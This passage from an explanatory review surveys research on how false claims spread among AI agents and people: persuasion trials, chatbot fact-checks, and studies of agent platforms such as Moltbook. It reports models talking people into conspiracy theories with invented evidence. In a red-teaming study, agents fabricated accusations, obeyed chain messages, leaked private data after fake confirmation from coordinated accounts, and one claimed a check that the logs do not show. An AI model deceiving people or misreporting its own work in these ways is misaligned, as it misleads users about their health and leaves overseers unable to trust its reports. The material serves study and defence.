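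The agents communicated in one of three networks: everyone linked to everyone, a branching tree, or two separate communities. For most models, the final level of acceptance was similar in all three. Opinions settled sooner in the two communities. For example, with the Qwen models, the last switch to acceptance came after 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.1 when everyone was linked. The researchers suggest that agents with more contacts receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance.

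Network structure may still matter in other settings, even though acceptance was similar in these three networks. All agents could search the same web, so the promoter's articles could reach them in the first round whoever their contacts were. The web acted much like a shared assistant, whose errors can reach groups that have no contact with each other. With only five honest agents, a claim also had little distance to travel. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that clustering had a clear effect when agents could hear about a claim only from their contacts.

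Acceptance of the claims also persisted after their promoter stopped sending messages and publishing articles in the fifth round. By the tenth, it had changed by less than one percentage point in the two models tested. The promoter's articles were still available and the honest agents kept their notes, so stored text could sustain the belief, as well as the opinions of other agents. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues had no memory and kept an opinion only because they saw others holding it.

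Some agents went on to give advice based on what they had accepted. According to 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers picked 260 of the claims and asked the honest agents for three recommendations after each discussion. Depending on the model and on whether the agents could search again, 13% to 76% of the answers included something that didn't exist, and it came first in at least 65% of those answers. Searching again lowered Qwen3-32B's share of such answers only from 76% to 73%, since the search could bring back the same articles.

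### Can simulated agents stand in for people?

Many researchers give an AI agent a person's age, politics and habits and treat its answers as a human's. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested this practice in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, using three surveys in which 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea had judged false claims about health, climate change and politics. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The researchers gave language models a profile of each participant, including information about the people that participant talks to, and asked the models to answer as the participant would.

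The rates of belief and sharing in the simulated answers were moderately close to the real ones. But the models barely distinguished belief from willingness to share. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 1 means they always rise and fall together.

| Survey | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 |
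| Politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People sometimes share claims they don't believe, so a correction that changes their beliefs may not stop them from sharing the claim. A simulation whose agents share only what they believe would not capture this.

The simulated people were also too predictable. Their profiles explained 58% to 87% of the variation in their answers, compared with 4% to 23% for real people. Part of this gap may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models for each profile before comparing them. Averaging removes random variation, which the answers of individual people still contain. It probably also strengthened the link between belief and sharing.

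Averaging is a weaker explanation for why the models relied on the wrong information. People's attitudes and personal networks both helped predict what they believed and shared. The simulated answers depended mostly on attitudes such as trust in science, and leaving out the network information made little or no difference. Networks also came up relatively rarely in the models' written reasoning. In a small sample of an open model's training data, the text often linked misinformation to trust in science and social media use, so the models may be repeating what researchers have written most about.

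This is a serious problem for studying trust networks. Networks can still have an effect in a simulation, because an agent's contacts influence it through actual messages rather than a description in its profile. But a model that misjudges how much a person's contacts matter may also misjudge how that person would react to those contacts' messages. Too little randomness could distort the results further, since occasional exceptions to people's usual thresholds can determine whether long ties speed up or slow the spread of a claim.

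In the journal *npj Complexity*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, object to simulated people on more general grounds. They argue that these agents would be a poor tool for explaining social processes even if their known technical faults disappeared. Their example is a 1969 model by Frank Bass of how new products spread. If *F* is the share of people who already have the product, the share who get it in the next step is

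(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

Here *p* measures the influence of advertising and *q* the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1% of the population adopts the product in the first year, and 4.25% adopts it in the year after half of the population has it. Changing only *q* shows how much word of mouth contributes.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing this formula with 100 AI agents that talk about the product. One conversation must represent a year of changing opinions. Much of what the agents say is irrelevant if they talk freely, and keeping them on topic makes the conversation unnatural. A fixed rule, such as adopting the product after seeing six advertisements, would make the decisions clear but the conversations pointless. Each agent must also keep its personality for decades while changing its mind in a believable way. If the product spreads too fast at the end,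 the researcher has to rewrite prompts because there is no single number to adjust.

This is a thought experiment, and not every simulation has all of these problems. Baumann and Starnini, for instance, first measured how agents respond to their contacts and then used the resulting curves to predict cascades. Passaro and colleagues' lists of probabilities work in a similar way. With this approach, researchers can keep an agent's responses fixed while they change the network, which lets them isolate the network's effect, but the agents can't argue or explain themselves.

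### Studying AI agents for their own sake

The objections to simulated people are much weaker when the aim is to learn about AI agents. Qwen3-32B's 95% acceptance rate describes what this model did in that setting, so it doesn't have to match the rate for any group of people. Savcisens and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about human behaviour, and Flint and colleagues distinguish their work from attempts to simulate human behaviour.

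For these results to carry over, the simulated agents have to resemble the ones people use. The agents in the persuasion study, for example, couldn't look anything up. CoevolveSim used only models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models have. Prompts also affect how agents behave, as Zhang and Krishnamurthy's explainers and verifiers show. Results that hold across several models and prompts, such as the advantage of well-connected committed agents, are therefore more likely to carry over to real agents than any particular percentage.

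The objections apply in full again when a network contains people. A simulation may correctly predict that Ana's agent will convince Ben's agent that beetroot juice works, but Ben himself decides whether to stop taking his tablets. A model of a mixed network therefore needs separate measurements for its human members. The November 2026 study of energy policies and messaging apps took people's thresholds from experiments with real participants. These simulations include no comparable measurements of how a person responds when a trusted friend's agent passes on a false medical claim.

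## Trials and records of people asking an assistant about a claim

Researchers have run trials in which they put questions such as whether beetroot juice can replace blood-pressure tablets to thousands of real people. Simulated people can't show how Ben would react if he asked an assistant that question. Chatbots on social media now answer similar questions in public. Whether such answers reduce false beliefs depends on how often the assistant is right and how far people follow it.

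### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI model could change beliefs that people already held. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model argued against the theory and answered each person's own reasons in a randomly chosen group, and discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, with the rest.

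In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27% of the treated group no longer leaned towards the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. Participants' belief in that experiment had not measurably recovered after ten days or after two months.

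A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief in it didn't fall significantly, which suggests the model doesn't talk people out of everything, but the group was too small to be sure.

In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In the corrected files that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The more exact figures above come from the original version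 and may shift slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, so the main finding looks solid.

### Facts do most of the work

Later trials suggest that the effect comes from the evidence the model provides. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger reductions in belief to factual arguments rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election.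 Conversations reduced their confidence in this belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

If the model persuades people mainly through facts, it should be less effective when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the model lowered belief in people's own theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. This was roughly half the effect in the 2024 trial, but the conversations still lowered belief by 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts did. In the Trump case, the model argued less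 from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it.

The lasting effects were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no measurable effect on belief in theories about a later church shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

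In these trials, the researchers told the model which side to take. Ben's question wouldn't include that instruction, so an assistant would first have to work out that the beetroot claim is false. The trials therefore measure how well a model can persuade people, but not how often it would persuade them of something true.

### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Models can be as persuasive when arguing for false beliefs as when arguing against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the model was a version of GPT-4o. The first two versions were allowed to invent evidence.

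| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 23% |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the average effects in the two directions did not differ significantly, but large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

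People didn't seem to notice they were being misled. In the first experiment, when the model promoted the theory, people thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

Instructing the model to argue truthfully cut the rise in belief by about two thirds, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. Some of the effect remained, because a selection of true statements can also mislead. For example, an assistant could persuade Chloe to stop taking her tablets by truthfully saying that beetroot juice lowers blood pressure a little and then listing the tablets' side effects.

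Costello and colleagues also corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The result is encouraging, but participants had just learned that the AI might have deceived them, and they received the correction within minutes, neither of which happens when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

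### AI fact-checks of news headlines

Tests with news headlines come closer to Ben's situation, because the model has to assess the claims itself. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and others either saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or could choose to open them. Half the participants said which headlines they believed, and the other half said which they would share.

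ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13. Its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in the true ones.

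The average effect combines benefits and harms. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9 points and willingness to share it by 10, perhaps because people took "I can't confirm this" as a sign that the story might be true. But people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

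Newer models with web search make far fewer such mistakes. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one with left-leaning sources and one with right-leaning sources. The bots correctly identified 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the bot and the experiment. The 705 participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after asking a bot about it. The table shows the average change in trust in each of the two experiments.

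| Headline | Bot called it true | Bot called it false |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | +0.45 and +0.27 | −0.78 and −0.85 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. On these figures, such a bot raises trust in true headlines on average if slightly more than half of its definite verdicts on them are correct. The GPT-5.1 bots were well above that level, but ChatGPT 3.5, with three correct verdicts and four wrong ones, was below it. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 in one experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the other.

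The bots had an easier task than an assistant would have with a new rumour, which nobody would have fact-checked yet. All the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the bots had instructions to cite such sites where possible. Participants also rated every headline twice, and no comparison group re-rated headlines without a bot, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

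Regular help might also weaken people's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a month-long study, found that an AI chatbot improved people's accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. This decline is much less certain than the effects on belief, because the study had only 67 participants and each unassisted test contained four new items. If the effect is real, people in a trust network would pass on more false claims whenever they didn't ask the assistant.

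### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, which reported on an earlier version of the study, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on the site.

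On a small set of posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the bots were closer to human performance than their scores alone would suggest. Agreement was higher when the researchers queried Grok through its developer interface. Testing a model that way may therefore overstate the accuracy of the product people use.

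When both bots rated the same post, they agreed in about 53% of cases, and in about 14% one called it true and the other false. Such disagreement gives a user a reason to be careful, which a shared mistake does not. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked both bots about a false claim that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Both said it was true, according to The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*.

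People who asked Grok about a claim were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In a survey experiment, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

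He and colleagues saw a similar division when they let people choose a bot. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. However, when the researchers assigned the bots, people also followed correct verdicts from the other side's bot. Partisan choice may matter mainly because it determines which answers people see. If the bots make different mistakes, liberals and conservatives will end up with different errors.

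A public answer can reach people who never asked, but it may also displace other corrections. Evidence cited by He and colleagues suggests that people used Community Notes less after the bots arrived. X attaches these user-written notes to misleading posts, whereas a bot's reply sits in the thread below. If replies replaced notes, fewer readers might see a correction, although the decline could have other causes.

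The survey experiment measured what people believed after reading an answer, not whether they then shared the post. Comparing posts that received an answer with posts that didn't would not show whether answers affect sharing, because people are more likely to ask about posts that are already spreading. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that randomly delayed or hid some answers.

### Mistakes in news and election answers

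Some people see an AI's mistakes without having asked it a question. In December 2024, an Apple feature for summarising phone notifications wrongly summarised a BBC alert as saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, so readers trusted it as they would the BBC. Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. Complaints about the feature concerned individual headlines, so they don't show how often its summaries were wrong.

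For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The journalists also counted missing or misleading sources, opinions presented as fact and a lack of context as problems, so 45% is not the share of false answers. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. In an earlier round, published in February 2025, the BBC alone found significant problems in 51% of answers.

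The 20% figure comes closest to measuring false information, but the problems with sources matter too, as they do when an AI relays a message.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026. It used a narrower definition of failure, counting answers on voting logistics that were wrong or out of date. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports that 14% of the chatbots' October answers failed. The rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web.

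Without a baseline, these rates don't show whether the assistants made people's beliefs less accurate. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who use an assistant with similar people who rely on their usual sources.

### What people tell others afterwards

Most of this evidence stops with the person who asked and doesn't follow what that person then told others.

The fourth experiment in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' study of AI that promotes conspiracies came closest to filling this gap. Its 1,272 participants each talked to one of four newer models about their conspiracy theory. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish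 a post against it rose by 22 points. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Change in share who would post in support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 points | +9 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | +21 points | +9 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16 points | +4 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | −14 points | −21 percentage points |

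GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models convinced people, but the increases in supportive posts were small and not statistically significant. People whom an AI talks out of a false belief may therefore start to spread the correction, while those it talks into one may mostly keep it to themselves.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. Any long conversation about whether a theory is true may also make people more cautious about posting it, as rating the accuracy of a headline does. Every participant in this experiment had such a conversation, so there was no comparison group without one. Added caution would make debunking look more effective than it is and promotion less effective, but it wouldn't easily explain why so many more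 people wanted to post against the theory.

All the posts were hypothetical, so nobody's friends read them. A public post also differs from a message to a family chat, where a mistake may have milder consequences and people may feel a duty to warn others. Someone who wouldn't publish the beetroot claim under their own name might still send it to an aunt with high blood pressure.

Other trials give only partial answers. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), accuracy labels from ChatGPT made people more willing to share headlines, especially those that suited their politics. With the vague label "somewhat accurate", people were nearly twice as likely to share headlines that favoured their own side as headlines that favoured the other. People could therefore take a cautious answer from an assistant as permission to share what they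 already wanted to.

Participants in Costello and colleagues' 2024 trial became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their former theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. These reactions could have opposite effects on a network. If Ben argues with the man at his gym, the correction could spread. If Ben stops talking to the man, he hears fewer false claims, but the man loses a contact who could have corrected him.

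The effect on a population also depends on how many people ask. Suppose a share *u* of those who hear a claim consult an assistant, and a correct answer cuts their chance of passing it on by a fraction *c*. If the reproduction number is *R* without the assistant, it becomes

*R*(1 − *uc*).

If *R* is 1.2 and an answer halves the chance that someone passes the claim on, more than a third of the people who hear the claim must ask the assistant about it before it stops spreading. If only a tenth ask, *R* falls to 1.14 and the claim spreads almost as before. The people who ask may also be the ones who already doubted the claim and would not have shared it anyway, which would make *c* much smaller than in a trial where researchers pay everyone to take part. An assistant that checks incoming claims without being asked would avoid this problem, but its mistakes would also reach everyone.

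## Observations of live platforms where personal agents talk

An assistant that checks incoming messages will increasingly read ones that other people's assistants wrote. On a few live platforms, agents already spend most of their time reading and answering each other, while their owners watch or ignore them.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal company platform with more than 100 always-on agents. Each acted for a particular person and ran every few minutes to decide what to do. The agents could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings and trade goods. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. After several weeks, when the agents had built reputations and relationships, a team staged attacks to find weaknesses that don't appear when an agent is tested alone.

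### A false accusation

In one attack, the team got an agent to post an accusation of suspicious behaviour against another agent and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the accuser. Others made up evidence, claiming, for example, that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

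The attacker never posted anything, so its reputation was never at risk. The accusation appeared under the name of an agent whose owner had neither written nor approved it. People may avoid posting falsehoods to protect their reputations, but this doesn't restrain someone who can spread a claim through another person's agent.

Much of this resembles herding, because a vote shows that an agent agrees but not what evidence it has. The invented evidence makes such a herd harder to break. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, one contrary piece of public evidence can break a herd that rests on two pieces. If three followers add invented observations that the others believe, the herd appears to rest on five pieces, and it takes four contrary pieces before the next agent with doubts can stop following.

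The votes against the dissenter may also have mattered, because a forum that ranks posts by votes could hide the kind of dissent that made Bellina and colleagues' models less likely to conform.

The number of comments doesn't show how many agents believed the accusation. Some commented because the team had nudged them, and at least one commented to object. Microsoft Research reports no comparison with a true accusation, a false one that got no early support, or a similar network of people, who also join in public shaming. The accusation was also unusually hard to check. A model learns about blood-pressure tablets in training, but it can learn what another agent did last week only from records or other agents. The result is therefore more relevant to a rumour that Farid is about to lose his job than to a medical claim.

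### One source posing as several

In another attack, three accounts controlled by the team told agents about an audit that didn't exist, and each cited the other two as independent confirmation. Some agents refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential". Many others believed the accounts and disclosed private information, and one of these claimed to have completed a check that didn't appear in the system's logs.

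This attack exploits the rule behind complex contagion, because anyone with three accounts can meet a threshold of three if the receiver can't tell that one person controls them all. Three relatives' agents that had all read the same web page would provide no more independent evidence than those accounts, but they wouldn't stand out in Ana's family chat as three unknown accounts would.

Microsoft Research doesn't report how many agents complied or whether one account would have persuaded just as many. The attack shows that some agents accepted false confirmation, but not how many confirming accounts they needed. A third attack needed only one source. All six agents in the test group obeyed a chain message and passed it on, and it circulated for more than 12 minutes until the agents reached their activity limits. This was a simple contagion, but it spread an instruction, which an agent can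 follow without believing anything new.

In a fourth attack, an agent reworded the attacker's request and presented it as its own, so the next agent could not see where the request came from. Some agents also forwarded made-up security alerts to their owners, but the study doesn't report whether the owners believed them.

### Caution that spread

A few agents became more careful during the study. One, whose instructions included only a general request to protect its owner's private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

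The forum that had spread the accusation could therefore also spread resistance. Microsoft Research gives no success rates for the attacks before and after the statement, so it is unclear how much this helped. Agents can also be too wary, as Banerjee and Moghaddas's highly sceptical agents were. The agents on Microsoft's platform ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but they may also invent more convincing evidence.

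### Attention and replies on Moltbook

Moltbook, the agent-only network that opened in late January 2026, gave outside researchers a much larger record, and nobody had to stage the activity. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. A belief they pick up on Moltbook could therefore reach their owners.

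A hierarchy formed almost at once. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality in the first 12 days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if a few have nearly everything. It was 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early collected more upvotes, partly because they had more time. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement but 46% of betweenness, a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. A few accounts could therefore strongly affect whether a claim spreads from one group to another. They may not keep that position, since *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting core of influential agents.

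Attention rarely led to conversation. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Posts without any comment | 59.6% |
| Commented threads in which no comment got a reply | 85.6% |
| Commented threads to which the author never returned | 91.4% |
| Comments with no argumentative connection to the post | 64.6% |

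*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 34% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, some of them cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16% of all messages. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post.

Open disagreement was very rare on Moltbook. A classifier labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflicts, and the 6.7 million comments received about 1,100 downvotes. Agents would seldom have objected to a false claim, but they would seldom have read it with interest either. The classifier may have missed some disagreement, since *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents objected when others broke a community's norms and that early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies.

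The platform's instructions explain part of this behaviour. Agents regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. The checklist included commenting from early on, but voting was only added later. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became an explicit step. General advice to check claims before repeating them might have little effect for the same reason.

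It is also hard to say how much this differs from a network of people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents returned 3.3% of interactions, compared with published figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. But other studies of Moltbook found shares of about 1% (Price and colleagues) and 20% (Holtz), because they covered different periods and defined a link differently. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) calls the lack of a human baseline its most important gap. A fair comparison would apply the same measures to people discussing similar topics on a similar site.

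### The people behind the accounts

Some of the activity on this agent-only site came from people. In the site's first days, a security flaw let anyone post under any agent's name. The flaw also revealed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

Li tried to tell from the timing of posts which accounts people were steering. Agents check the site on a schedule, so their posts should come at fairly regular intervals unless a person intervenes. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the average interval. An account that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li could not classify 82% of all accounts because they had posted too rarely. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% scored below 0.5,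 which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human steering. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

Li also traced six stories that had made Moltbook famous, including claims that agents were conscious and had founded a religion about crustaceans. None started with a clearly autonomous account. Four appeared to have started with people, one came from a phrase in the platform's instructions, and the origin of the other was unclear.

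However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is steering an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting or commenting at the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or seconds and were clearly automated. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours. A quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, but the owner may not have written the posts. Li also attributes a later surge of regular accounts to those accounts not needing a new login, which contradicts the premise that owners had to log their agents in again. The true share of steered accounts could be far from 54.8%.

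Owners influence even fully automated accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. A false claim on Moltbook may therefore be a model's mistake, a person's belief or a deliberate lie. One operator can also run several accounts that appear independent. Four accounts that often commented within seconds of each other wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all on a single day.

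### What spread on Moltbook

Researchers have measured how phrases and mentions of tools spread on Moltbook, but this does not measure the spread of false claims. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) tracked phrases of two to five words among 90,704 agents. They report that repeated exposure made an agent more likely to use a phrase, but each additional exposure had less effect. They contrast this pattern with complex contagion.

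Their estimates don't clearly support that contrast. Taken at face value, they imply that the probability of using a phrase rises from 0.8% without exposure to 8.8% after ten exposures and 21.8% after twenty, so the second ten exposures add more than the first ten. The returns diminish only in the log odds, the scale the model uses. In a second model, by contrast, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Two agents can also use the same two words without copying each other.

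*Behind the Prompt* (2026) estimated reproduction numbers between 1.09 and 1.39 for mentions of agent capabilities when the calculation included all agents on the platform, which would mean the mentions were spreading. The estimates rely on the share *a* of agents that mentioned a capability. The standard formula for this, −ln(1 − *a*)/*a*, always gives a result above 1. If 20% of agents mentioned a tool by coincidence, the formula would give 1.12, so a value slightly above 1 doesn't show that agents learned of the tool from each other.

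The famous stories that Li traced are more like false claims. On average, 91% of the messages about them were new posts and 9% were replies, which suggests that the stories spread through the main feed or from outside the site rather than through conversations. However, Li had complete threads for only 12% of comments, which inflates the share of new posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examined political propaganda but not its spread over time. None of these studies shows whether false claims travelled further on Moltbook than true ones.

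### Exposure or similarity

Suppose Ana's agent joins a forum full of dubious health claims and soon repeats them. The forum may have influenced the agent, or Ana may have given it an interest in alternative medicine, which led it to the forum. Researchers often can't distinguish between these explanations using only records of who talked to whom.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 Moltbook communities over 100 days and found that existing similarity between agents explained a community's shared style better than influence did. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and significantly less alike in eight, while the platform as a whole grew more diverse. Agents that stayed for a long time hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers already wrote like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. A community could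 therefore become more uniform without any agent influencing another. However, the study measured language, and an agent can accept a new claim without changing its style.

The same problem affects an audit of Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2023. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) reconstructed the activity of about 75,000 agents to find out whether toxic posts made them more toxic. An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity, and the highest-scoring 10% counted as toxic. The site doesn't record what its agents see, so the study counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent had commented on it.

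Toxic replies were more common after toxic posts. The more posts an agent had answered, the more likely it was to have written at least one toxic reply, and this probability was higher when the posts were toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered was enough to predict with 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic reply, while always guessing "yes" would have been 61% accurate.

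Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure makes agents more likely to become toxic, but much of the pattern could arise without any change in the agents. If every reply had a 2% chance of being toxic, regardless of what the agent had read, 64% of agents would have written a toxic reply after 50 comments and 95% after 150. Agents that have answered many toxic posts have also written many comments, so the number of toxic posts answered would predict whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply even if exposure had no effect. The difference between replies to toxic and harmless posts is more informative, but it may only mean that agents match the tone of the post they are answering, or that hostile agents choose hostile posts to answer. About 68% of the agents that wrote toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic, but a character description can encourage hostility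 without asking for it.

The models are also old. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote another 35%. Researchers could test whether exposure changes current agents by showing toxic posts to a random half of them and later comparing how both halves answer the same harmless posts. The same experiment would work with false claims, and a company with an internal platform like Microsoft's could run it.

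## Evidence on measures that limit the spread

Experiments like this could also test ways to stop a false claim from spreading. WhatsApp has tried one such measure, though without a control group. It originally let users forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once, then lowered the limit to 20 and, by 2019, to five.

### Limits on forwarding

Suppose everyone who believes the beetroot claim forwards it to as many people as the app allows, and each recipient has a 15% probability of accepting it. With a limit of 20 forwards, the reproduction number is 20 × 0.15 = 3, and the claim spreads. With a limit of five, it is 0.75, and the claim dies out after reaching about four believers on average.

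WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but a chat can be a group. A user who forwards a claim to five groups of 100 people reaches 500 recipients. The reproduction number, which is the average number of new forwarders each forwarder produces, then stays below 1 only if fewer than one recipient in 500 forwards the claim in the same way.

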